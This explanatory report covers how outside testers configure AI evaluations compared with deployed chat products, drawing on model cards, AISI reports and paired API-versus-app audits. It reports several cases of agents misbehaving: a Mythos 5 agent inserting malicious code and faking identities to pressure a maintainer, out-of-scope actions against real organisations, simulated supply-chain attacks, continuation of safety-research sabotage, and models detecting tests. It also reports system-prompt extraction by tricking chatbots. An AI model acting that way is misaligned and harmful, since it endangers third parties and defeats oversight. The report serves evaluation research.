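# System prompts and production settings in external testing of AI models

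## What separates a model from the product people use

A large language model is a neural network trained to write text by predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a chat product, such as ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, or Grok from xAI. Each product combines a model with instructions that the user does not see, tools such as web search, and software that filters and routes the traffic. Programmers can also use an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model and receive text.

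Researchers often test models through an API because software can send it thousands of questions, whereas a chat window is designed for one person typing. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, but that much of the evidence about the capabilities and risks of such systems comes from the API.

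An access surface is a route by which requests reach a model, and one model can have several. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August 2026 through its own API, its coding agent Grok Build, the code editor Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and gateways such as OpenRouter. According to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI's description of the model and its tests, the Grok website and phone apps would follow later. Anyone who tested Grok 4.6 at its release therefore tested a model that users of the Grok app did not yet have.

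Each surface has a deployed configuration, which is the full set of prompts, tools, settings, routing and filters under which a product serves its users. A tester who sends requests through the API and leaves every optional setting unchanged is using the API default. The configuration gap is the difference between the settings under which somebody tested a model and those under which people use it. The term covers only settings, so a tester still has to find out whether the answers differ too.

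### The path of one message

Suppose someone asks a chat app whether two medicines are safe to take together. Wang and colleagues divide the process between the question and the answer into nine layers.

The app may repackage the typed text before sending it on. The service then looks up the account's subscription, the features the company has switched on for it, and any experiment the company has put it in. Any of this can determine which variant of the model receives the question, so the name in the menu is not enough to identify the variant. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI promises that it never silently falls back to other models, which implies that a company could do so. In the same card's charts, Anthropic's model Fable 5 is labeled "max, with fallback", which seems to mean that another model takes over some of the requests.

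Next, the service puts other text in front of the question. The system prompt is text that the developer (the company that made the model) or an operator (a company that builds a product on the model) places before the user's messages to instruct the model. It may set a tone, forbid topics or describe the available tools. The service may also add the user's standing instructions, notes from earlier chats, and the conversation so far. The model receives all of this as one long input, so the question about the medicines may be a small part of it.

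Other settings control how the model writes. At each step, the model assigns a score z to every candidate for the next word, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. Sampling settings control how randomly it then picks a word. With temperature T, the probability of word i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all candidates, so a low temperature concentrates the choice on the most likely words and a high one spreads it out. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities together reach p. Reasoning effort, a newer setting, controls how much the model reasons before it answers. It can look like a choice of model. Wang and colleagues matched two entries in Google's menu, Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking, to a single model in the API, with the effort set low for one and high for the other.

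The request then reaches servers that group requests and store partial results for reuse. These servers run a particular version of the model's weights, the numbers set by training. One product name can cover several versions over time, and the version outsiders test before a release may differ from the one the public gets. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that outside evaluators received an early snapshot, while xAI's own results come from the final version unless stated otherwise.

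The model may use tools before it finishes its reply. On grok.com and x.com, Grok 4.20 can generate images and analyse videos people have posted, which the bare model cannot. A chat product may also search the web without being asked, so the reply about the medicines could come mostly from a page published that morning rather than from the model's training. Testers call the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns a scaffold, or harness.

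Safeguards are filters, classifiers and routing rules that block, replace or redirect answers. Wang and colleagues include filters in output processing instead of treating safeguards as a separate layer. This is too narrow, because xAI also filters inputs, and for Grok 4.20 these filters reject almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. When a filter rejects a request, the model's own tendency to answer or refuse has no effect. Finally, the app displays the text with headings, links and citations.

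An outsider's view of these layers is uneven. The table follows the nine layers of Wang and colleagues, with safeguards added to the last.

| Layer | What an outsider can do in the chat product | What an outsider can do through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Input handling | Set the text; guess at any repackaging | Set the whole request |
| Account and routing | See the plan and the model's name; guess at experiments and hidden switches | Choose a model identifier; guess at the routing behind it |
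| User context and memory | Switch off the visible features; guess at signals from the session | Set all of it |
| System prompt | Read what the developer publishes or users extract | Set one's own; guess at text the developer adds |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Pick a mode, where the menu has one | Set what the developer exposes |
| Servers | Guess | Guess |
| Model version | See a name | Name a version, without proof of which weights answer |
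| Tools | Switch some off | None run unless the tester asks for them |
| Output processing, safeguards and display | See the final page; guess at filters | See the raw reply; guess at filters |

Testers like the API because they can set more of the options themselves, as the right-hand column shows. But those settings control a different pipeline from the app's. A tester who sets the temperature in an API request learns nothing about which temperature the app uses. Careful testing in the chat window leaves uncertainty too. Wang and colleagues used fresh accounts, turned off memory and opened a new browser profile for each trial, but they could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they began each question with a sentence asking the model not to search. They also could not verify that the app and the API used the same weights, and they call this a central limitation.

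### Text that developers add to API requests

Some models receive hidden text before the user's prompt even in default API requests. The phrase "API default" suggests that nothing is added, and Wang and colleagues assume this when they write that default API requests lack the hidden system prompts of the chat products.

xAI has documented the practice itself. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) the company describes a safety system prompt that it injects before every conversation, the API included. A programmer may write a system message too, but xAI appends it to its own text. The company deployed its coding model Grok Code Fast 1, which it also offers through the API, with the same kind of fixed prefix, as xAI (2025) reported in that model's card. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found prefix prompts for Grok models served by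 API in the public repository where xAI posts its prompts. The added text matters for results. In the card for Grok 4, where xAI (2025) gave figures for the API and for the website separately, the company found that the model refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained the refusal policy. So a tester who sends Grok 4 Fast harmful requests with an empty system prompt measures the model together with xAI's written policy, and cannot take the policy out.

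For OpenAI, the evidence comes from users. On 15 August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right one. He then added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, and got the right date in French. A model cannot learn today's date in training, so this is good evidence that it receives something besides the caller's text. The rest of the hidden text is less certain. Willison reproduced a version extracted by another user, which describes the model as "an AI assistant accessed via an API" and sets its wordiness to 3 on a scale of 10. He could not confirm the wording, although the model also gave its setting as about 3 when he asked. In a thread headed *TO OPENAI* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted an overlapping text with the same date, which also included an instruction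 to avoid heavy formatting. The two versions support each other somewhat, unless one user copied from the other.

Another forum thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (February 2026), shows the practical harm to testers. A tester needed a fixed date to test a scheduling agent, so he told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models complied. GPT-5 mini replied that it was 12 February and explained that his instruction conflicted with a higher-ranking system message. He complained that he could no longer measure what he cared about, because his test had partly become a test of how models resolve conflicting dates. Conflicting dates also give a model a clue that the scenario is staged, which complicates studies of whether models behave differently when they detect a test.

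GPT-5.2 may have received hidden text even though it accepted the false date. A reply in the same thread quotes a long hidden prompt for it, with instructions to be concise, engage warmly and avoid flattery. If the quotation is accurate, a researcher who measures GPT-5.2's tendency to flatter at the API default is partly measuring the effect of an instruction against flattery. Counts of tokens, the word fragments that models read and companies bill by, may not help to detect such additions. In an older thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a developer sent an 11-token request to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. Its reply included an unrequested statement that its knowledge ran to October 2023, but the reported input was still 11 tokens. The statement is weak evidence that OpenAI had added text, because a model might produce it from its training alone.

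The Future of Life Institute reports that the system prompts Anthropic publishes for its website and phone apps do not apply to its API, but Anthropic may still add other text to Claude API requests. For Google, the only evidence is the test above. Two Gemini models accepted a made-up date, as expected if Google adds no date, but GPT-5.2 accepted it too.

So "API default" means only that the tester has set nothing, though the developer may have set a lot.

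### What the tester wants to know

Whether any of this spoils a test depends on its purpose. A tester may want to know the most a model can do, what it tends to do, or how a product affects its users, and each question requires different settings.

Elicitation is testing that tries to bring out the most a model can do. The usual worry is misuse, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. Testers want filters removed because a filter that blocks the answer would hide the ability, and a determined person may get around the filter. xAI removed its safeguards before testing Grok 4 Fast for dangerous capabilities. To test hacking, it placed the model in a scaffold with tools such as code execution and gave it Cybench, a set of 40 exercises in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. The model solved 30%. The right settings for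 elicitation are those that help the model perform well, such as no filters, good tools and high reasoning effort.

A test of a model's ability need not use the chat product's system prompt, and a bare API test can be valid. A multiple-choice virology exam requires only the questions. For hacking, a bare request would badly understate the model's ability, since it could not run any code. Outside testers face a further limit with a model such as Grok 4 Fast, because the fixed safety prefix stays in place and any refusal counts as a failure, so their scores are better read as a lower bound on its ability.

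It is harder to choose one correct configuration for testing a model's tendencies, such as lying, flattering or helping with a crime, because they change with the prompt. In xAI's audit of Grok 4.20, for example, which model went along with misuse more often depended on the system prompt. Grok 4.1 did so in 33% of cases in chat and 24% in tasks where the model acts as an agent, compared with 14% and 18% for Grok 4.20. When the auditors overrode the system prompt, the order reversed, with Grok 4.1 going along in 20% of cases and Grok 4.20 in 32%. xAI attributes this to the newer model following system prompts better, including those that encourage misuse.

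It therefore makes sense to test for a tendency under the default setting, the prompts that real products use, and prompts that a malicious operator might write, and to report each result separately. The API allows this because testers can write the system prompt. Even so, it can be unclear which condition a published number describes. On MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models state what they believe when pressed to lie, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning on, and adding one line telling it to be truthful cut that to 21%. xAI writes in one part of the model card that it has added such an instruction to the model's deployment, and in another that the deployed prompt contains none. Some tests also cannot run in the product's own configuration. MASK replaces the system prompt, which would interfere with a Grok 4.20 mode in which several copies of the model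 work together, each under its own instructions, so xAI published no MASK result for that mode.

Testing how a product affects its users requires the whole deployed configuration. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, tested two chatbots before opening them to the public. GovTech treated each chatbot as a black box, with its system prompt, document retrieval and guardrails all running, and sent it prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. There were 1,600 plain prompts and 33,600 more made by applying attack templates to the plain ones. The two chatbots responded notably differently, which a test of the underlying model would have missed. Goh and colleagues attribute this to differences in the chatbots' configuration and context.

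GovTech's team also ran its tests through an API. They recommend that developers expose a single API for the entire application, so that test requests pass through everything a user's message would. A bare test of a model's public API leaves out most of the product. In August 2026 Willison pointed out a passage in Claude Opus 5's system prompt meant to keep the chatbot from giving wrong answers about export controls. Someone who tests the same model through the API, without that prompt, may record errors that users of the app never see. A bare test also lacks stored memories of the user and a long conversation, so if either of these makes a chatbot's answers worse, the test will miss the harm.

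xAI (2025) evaluated both versions of Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt, which removes one difference between the tested model and the product but doesn't address routing or memory. Some protections for users also don't depend on the text. Goh and colleagues note that an application with a poor score may still be safe to release because, for instance, a login requirement can deter attackers.

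### Context validity

Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how well behaviour in a laboratory predicts behaviour outside it. Following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler, Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts for AI tests: whether the prompts resemble what people send, whether the task resembles what people want done, and whether the environment resembles the one in which people use the system. Context validity concerns the environment, and is the degree to which a result from one testing environment holds in another. A benchmark made of real users' questions can do well on the first two parts and still have poor context validity if the tester sends those questions to a bare API and then draws conclusions about an app.

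A test result applies to the settings that produced it, because changing a setting can change the result as much as changing the model can. The Grok 4.6 card gives a clear example from EEBench, a benchmark of circuit and chip design. Grok 4.6 scored 60.0% at the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort and 53.0% at "high", in the same scaffold. Its predecessor, Grok 4.5, scored 50.9% at "high". Raising the effort by one level therefore added 7 points, while the new version of the model added about 2. A score of 60% for Grok 4.6 is incomplete without the effort level and scaffold, and xAI does state both. The comparison with rival companies is looser because each of their models ran in its own maker's scaffold at its own top or near-top setting, so a rival's lead could come from the model or from the software around it.

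An API result can still be evidence about a product, but applying it to the product needs separate support. The most direct support is a paired audit, in which a researcher sends the same prompts through two access surfaces and compares the answers. Wang and colleagues did this for seven chat systems and found that API scores were higher on average, though the difference varied greatly by system and benchmark. Without such a comparison, a reader can list the settings that differ between test and product but has no good way to tell which of them mattered.

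## What outside testers report about the settings they used

In eight reports from 2025 and 2026, outside testers varied widely in how much they disclosed about their settings. Testers with special access to a model did not always disclose the most about how they used it.

Four of the eight come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models for dangerous abilities, often before release and with the developer's cooperation. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers hacking tests from April 2026, and *Incident Report* (2026) covers a later round that went wrong. The other two deal with sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would undermine work on AI safety. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage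 AI safety research* extends the test to newer models.

The remaining four come from other testers. Two have already come up, one by Goh and colleagues, who tested two Singapore government chatbots, and one by Wang and colleagues. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tests whether Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus serves speakers of some English dialects worse than others. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) looks at whether ChatGPT encourages delusional thinking in long conversations.

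| Report | Model or product | Access surface | System prompt | Tools or scaffold | Sampling settings and reasoning effort | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, sabotage | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 (pre-release), GPT-5 | Not stated | AISI's own, for an imitation of Claude Code | Imitation of Claude Code's tools; another model invents their output | Reasoning on and off for two models; sampling not stated | Not stated |
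| AISI, hacking, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and older models | Not stated | Not stated | Network access; scaffold not stated | Not stated, but token budgets given | Not stated |
| AISI, sabotage, April 2026 | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (pre-release), Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | Not stated | Simulated research agent, no human help | Not stated | Not stated |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | Seven models, including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Not stated | Virtual machine with open internet | Not stated | Cyber classifiers off |
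| Goh and colleagues | Two government chatbots | The applications' API | The product's own | The product's document retrieval | The product's own | On |
| Harvey and colleagues | Rufus, and a copy of it on GPT-4o mini | Phone app, by hand; API for the copy | The product's own; an unverified text for the copy | The product's own; none for the copy | The product's own; temperature 0 for the copy | The product's own; not reproduced in the copy |
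| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | ChatGPT website, by hand; API through OpenRouter | The product's own; not stated for the API | The product's own; not stated for the API | GPT-5 in its Instant version; sampling not stated | The product's own; not stated for the API |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems | Chat websites, by automated browser; API | The product's own; none for the API, then circulated texts | Off, except Gemini's web search | Product and API defaults, then API settings varied | The product's own; not stated for the API |

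For AISI's hacking tests and its April sabotage tests, "not stated" means that the information isn't in the blog post. AISI published longer technical reports alongside two of those three posts. For the papers, "not stated" means that the information isn't in the description of the method.

AISI tested outside the consumer products, while the other four groups each sent at least some prompts through the real product. Those four are unusual. Kirgis and colleagues describe automated testing through the API as the method everyone uses, and they ran their study partly to show its limits. Across the eight reports, sampling settings get the least attention. Only the reports by Harvey and by Wang mention temperature, and both do so when describing a request to the API.

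### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Developers let AISI disable the cyber classifiers, the filters that catch attempts to use a model for hacking. Most testers can't do this. AISI disabled them in July 2026 while comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It also gave the agents open internet access, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it too. Seven models made 122 attempts, 43 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

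AISI's post does not describe the agents' instructions in detail, but OpenAI's account of the episode does. The prompt told the agents to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, the kind of hacking puzzle that makes up Cybench. It listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope.

In 10 of the 122 attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created false identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

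Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 attempts, and 2 came from GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1 of its 35 attempts. These figures are unreliable as rates. The attempts weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. In a number of attempts, a mistake in the task prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, though some agents behaved this way with a correct prompt. The post does not break down the faulty prompts by model, so they could explain some of the gap between the two.

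AISI writes that the configurations it tested, with open internet access and disabled classifiers, are not for sale and do not reflect how the public accesses these models. One documented attempt is enough to show that a model can deceive strangers to complete a task without being told to. But it is much harder to say how often paying customers would see this, since a classifier might have stopped the agent at its first exploit. The game-like instructions may also have affected the agent's behavior. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was acting on the real world, and how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

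In response to the episode, AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and says it will require a justification each time it allows internet access. These changes are sensible, but they make it harder to compare models over time. If an agent can no longer download a tool that an earlier agent could, a lower score for the newer model may be due to the network rules.

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour, this time in simulation. It reported in September 2026 that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), published at Astra's release, that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions by the model. A simulation's results describe what a ChatGPT subscriber would encounter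 only if the simulation reproduces those protections.

### Token budgets and model versions

For its April 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, AISI reports almost none of the settings in the table, but it does report how many tokens each model could use on a task. The limit was 50 million tokens per attempt on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. The limit was 100 million on a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

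These scores depend on the token limit. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million limit, and AISI expects that it would have gone further with more. Older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 stopped at 10 million tokens, so comparing each model at its own limit would mix progress in the models with a tenfold difference in tokens. AISI avoids this by plotting steps completed against tokens used, so readers can compare models at the same token count. In a later post, AISI says that raising the limit changes measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. Someone chatting with a model in an app uses nowhere near 100 million tokens on a request, so this setting is for judging what a determined and well-funded attacker might achieve.

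The model behind a name can also change between tests. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, about a month after the first version finished it in 3. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large in either direction could occur about a quarter of the time even if both versions had the same chance of success. The stronger evidence of improvement is that the newer version finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, when no model had finished it before. Because the version can change, a claim about "Mythos Preview" needs a date or version number.

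Press coverage may or may not include such caveats. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reported that GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts and added that results from a controlled research setting do not directly describe the publicly released version.

### Rebuilding a coding agent

Souly and colleagues made the most thorough attempt among the eight to recreate a deployed configuration. They wanted to see how models behave as research assistants inside an AI company, and they would not have learned much about that by giving a bare model a question.

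AISI started from Petri, an open-source testing tool that it credits to Anthropic. In Petri, an evaluator model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout this study) writes the system prompt for the model under test, defines its tools, sends messages as the user and makes up what the tools return. When the evaluator had little guidance, it sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or returned obviously fake results.

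To fix this, the researchers copied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They routed its traffic through a proxy and read the requests it sent to Anthropic's API to work out its tools, its pattern of requests and how it manages a long context. They used this to write a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools. The evaluator still played the user and invented the tool results, but it no longer designed the environment.

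The researchers also measured how closely their imitation resembled real use. AISI's staff use Claude Code for their own work, so the researchers had logs of real sessions. They had a model summarise each session as a task and ran the same tasks through the imitation, which left the environment as the main difference. Each judging model then saw a real transcript and an imitation side by side and had to pick the one from a test. Guessing would give 50%. The best judge, the pre-release Opus 4.5, got 62%, and most did worse than chance. When the researchers instead put a single transcript in a model's context and asked whether it came from a test, models answered "yes" about as often for real sessions as for imitations.

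This is good evidence that the imitation looks realistic to the models, with some reservations. A judge that scores well below 50% may have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, but each judge produced its own imitation transcripts. Opus 4.5 was therefore comparing its own work with another model's, which could explain some of its 62%. GPT-5 took no part in these comparisons, although the paper's opening summary refers to all models. The real sessions also came from AISI's offices, while the scenario places the model inside Anthropic, in a hypothetical in-house version of Claude Code. Nobody outside Anthropic can check how closely that scenario resembles the company's actual internal setup.

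The imitation worked much less well on the tasks AISI cared about. Every judge found the imitations more test-like than real sessions when the scenarios offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be unavoidable here, since it could reasonably doubt that anyone would give it such sensitive work. They add that the test remains a fair guide if the same tasks would raise the same suspicion in real use. That is true, but it only helps if such tasks come up in real use, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

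The problem remained in the follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues), which tested four Claude models, including early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Across 297 scenarios, AISI found no model that started sabotage on its own, but all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so the absence of sabotage is weaker evidence about real use than it appears.

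AISI then gave each model a history in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the work, to see whether the model would continue. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. AISI acknowledges that models may not encounter such histories in the real world, though one agent could inherit another's unfinished work. The 7% rate is separate from the result for Mythos Preview when it starts without that history.

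The testers' access also differed between models. AISI could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not GPT-5's. One of its measures counts how often a model mentions, in its reasoning or its answer, that it might be in a test. The pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 in 26.5% and 36.3%. If some of those extra mentions appear only in the reasoning, a count for GPT-5 will be too low because AISI couldn't read its full reasoning.

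The computers a test runs on can also give a model clues about the test. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. Copying a product's system prompt and tools will not hide clues like these.

### Four routes for testers without an invitation

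Academics, campaign groups and journalists usually have no arrangement with the developer. They can use the API, use the product by hand or through an automated browser, or build a copy of the product and test that.

Testing through the API is the cheapest route, and APIs are meant for automated requests, so automation alone breaks no rule. But the tester misses whatever the product adds. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's router, which moves sensitive conversations to a reasoning model and which outsiders cannot test at scale through software.

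Kirgis and colleagues used two OpenAI endpoints (API addresses that each serve a particular model), chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest. According to OpenAI's documentation as they describe it, these exist so that people can evaluate the models behind the chat product. They are about as close to that product as an ordinary customer can get through the API, but the researchers still found differences from the website. They also found that the GPT-5 endpoint behaved very differently in October 2025 than it had in August, under the same name, so the date belongs among a test's settings.

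Testers who copy messages into a chatbot's website by hand see what a user sees, but the work is laborious. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the open-source model Kimi K2 played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or mania. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT, graded each reply for eight behaviours such as flattery and referral to outside help, and pasted the reply back into Kimi K2 for the next turn. With 14 scenarios, two models and 20 turns per conversation, they collected 560 replies from the website. Seventeen undergraduates coded the transcripts. An API study could produce the same number of replies in minutes, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their small sample limits their conclusions.

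Testing by hand did not fully reproduce a user's experience either. The researchers used temporary chats on new accounts to keep one conversation from affecting the next, but this removed the memory of past chats, and they suspect that such memory makes delusions worse. They also paid for ChatGPT Plus, so their results may not hold for free accounts.

Harvey and colleagues put 720 prompts to Rufus in Amazon's phone app, again with a new account, clearing the chat history after each one. Using the real product let them check answers against the page the customer was looking at. When asked questions about a specific product, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly in 6 of 108 cases. When the same questions left out "is", as African American English and Singaporean English often do, in 25 of 36 cases it searched for other products instead of answering. A test of the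 model alone could not have found this, because the wrong behaviour was a product search.

Terms of service cause the least trouble when a person tests through the app, because companies expect people to use their apps. Harvey and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, they broke no terms. They asked only questions that Amazon had published as examples.

**Browser automation.** Wang and colleagues wrote a tool that opens a chat website, selects a model, submits a question and collects the answer. It holds every session at the last step until all are ready, then sends the same question to the websites and the APIs within seconds of each other, which would be hard to do by hand. The tool does this so that a model update cannot fall between the two.

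The method is still slow. To respect the companies' limits and avoid triggering bot detection, the researchers sent no more than 150 questions in any three hours and waited two hours whenever they hit a limit. They used 11 paid accounts and collected data from 6 March to 24 May 2026. The six general-ability benchmarks they started from contain 28,659 questions. At that rate, testing one system on all of them five times would take about four months, so they selected 858.

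Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT through Enterprise accounts, a real product that companies buy for their staff but most ChatGPT users don't have. Since routing can depend on the plan, their ChatGPT results may not apply to people on free or personal plans.

Terms of service are a serious obstacle to this method. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms may forbid browser automation even for research, and that anyone repeating their work may face legal or practical barriers. They released their tool with guidance to limit the rate of requests and comply with applicable terms. Someone checking a company's claims may therefore have to choose between a method the company allows and one that tests the product its customers use.

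Harvey and colleagues describe a faster alternative to testing a product directly. The auditor obtains the product's system prompt, if necessary by tricking the chatbot into revealing it, and gives it to the publicly available model the product runs on. The auditor can then use software to test this copy through the API.

They recommend testing a copy of a chatbot only when the auditor cannot test the real one. The auditor needs to know which model the product uses and what its system prompt contains. If either is unknown, results from the copy may mean little. If the auditor cannot reproduce the product's other guardrails, the copy may still be useful, but not for judging anything those guardrails affect. The auditor should always then run a small test of the real product to see whether the two behave alike.

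Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot from the education charity Khan Academy, is their example of a good candidate for testing through a copy. The underlying model was public knowledge, and in October 2024 they got a realistic-looking system prompt from the chatbot by asking for it. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, so an auditor who found wrong sums in a copy would be reporting a fault that the product may not have.

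The researchers tried the method themselves on Rufus, which they admit is a poor candidate. Amazon runs Rufus on its own private model and does not publish the prompt. To imitate it, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini a supposed Rufus prompt from a public GitHub repository, which they could not confirm was real. The copy answered 1,620 prompts without access to Amazon's products, so the researchers could judge only whether it seemed unsure, for instance by asking for clarification. On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed on this more than 90% of the time, and both did worse with minority dialects.

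That is a surprisingly good match for a copy with the wrong model and a doubtful prompt, though the agreement figure may overstate it. If unsure answers are uncommon, two chatbots will agree most of the time even if they have little in common. For example, two chatbots that were each unsure in 5% of answers, entirely at random, would agree about 90% of the time. The shared weakness on dialects is better evidence because the audit was looking for that pattern. Even so, the copy could not have revealed Rufus's most distinctive failure, its product searches.

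Once the auditor has the prompt, a copy audit requires little more than any other API test. Getting the prompt is more delicate. Harvey and colleagues stress that they did not try to extract private information from Rufus and relied on a text that someone else had posted. If a developer publishes its system prompt, auditors can skip that step and check that they are copying the right text.

AISI's imitation of Claude Code is close to a copy audit but uses a better source, intercepted requests. Claude Code sends its requests to the API from the user's side, so AISI could read them. Testers can't do this with a chat website, which assembles its prompt on the company's servers.

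### When a report leaves a setting out

Testers who don't state a setting may not have used the default, as AISI's hacking tests illustrate. AISI's post on Mythos Preview doesn't mention safeguards. Four months later, AISI said in its incident report that disabling classifiers and providing internet access were standard in its cyber testing. The April tests of Mythos Preview therefore probably also ran with classifiers off, but this is an inference from a later document about a different round of tests.

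The July tests show the same thing more directly. OpenAI disclosed that the agents were instructed to act as cybersecurity experts, but AISI's post does not mention this. Blog posts summarize work for a broad audience and leave out most of the method to save space. Testers of dangerous abilities may also have reasons not to publish a method that others could copy.

The omissions still limit what readers can conclude. Without a description of the scaffold, a reader can't tell whether Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones because of the model or because of a well-made scaffold. The reader can compare AISI's results with one another, assuming AISI treated the models alike, but not with anyone else's. Assuming that AISI used the API default wouldn't help, since a developer may add text to a default request anyway.

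Unreported settings also make it easier for a company to dismiss an unwelcome result. A developer can reply that the tester used the API and that the real product has protections the API lacks. This objection is sometimes fair. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o reinforced delusions more through the API than on the ChatGPT website, so a tester with only API results would have overstated the problem for people using the site. For GPT-5, however, the website did somewhat worse. A company that makes this reply therefore needs evidence that the API results overstate the problem.

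The objection that a tester used the wrong surface is weaker when the company itself recommended that surface. OpenAI's documentation presented the two endpoints in that study as a way to evaluate the chat models, so a researcher who relied on it can hardly be blamed for testing the wrong thing. The objection is stronger against a copy audit with an unverified prompt, because the tester has guessed at the product. In either case, the small manual check that Harvey and colleagues recommend would answer much of the objection. An auditor who has tested most prompts through the API could put a few dozen of them to the real product, note the date and the subscription, and publish both sets of answers.

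## Studies that send the same prompts to the API and to the chat product

Four groups of researchers have run paired audits of popular chatbots, and all four found that the API and the chat product gave different results. The product usually did worse, but the direction of the gap depended on the model, the behaviour tested and sometimes the month. None of the groups could establish what caused the gap.

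### Seven chat systems on nine benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest audit, testing two ChatGPT systems, three Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash in two modes. They asked each question five times through the API and five times through the chat product. Six of their nine benchmarks measure general ability, including GSM8K (school maths problems), MMLU (questions from 57 academic subjects), HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending for a passage) and WinoGrande (choosing which of two words fills a blank). AA-Omniscience tests knowledge of expert facts, and BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups.

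The ninth benchmark, AITA, measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or validate them when they don't deserve it. It is named after the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of the 100 test items pairs an original post whose writer the forum cleared of blame with a retelling of the quarrel from the opposing side. A model that clears both writers contradicts itself by siding with whoever is asking. The score is the share of pairs in which the model doesn't do this, so a higher score means less sycophancy.

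The same software scored both sets of answers, after removing the formatting that a website adds. For most benchmarks, GPT-4o mini extracted the final answer from each reply. The researchers checked 1,280 answers by hand, mostly ones marked wrong, and agreed with the software on 98.7% of them. Scoring errors are therefore unlikely to explain gaps of several points.

On average, the systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat product. All seven did better through the API, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). API scores were higher in 52 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark. After correction for multiple comparisons, 42 of these differences were statistically significant, and 40 of those favoured the API.

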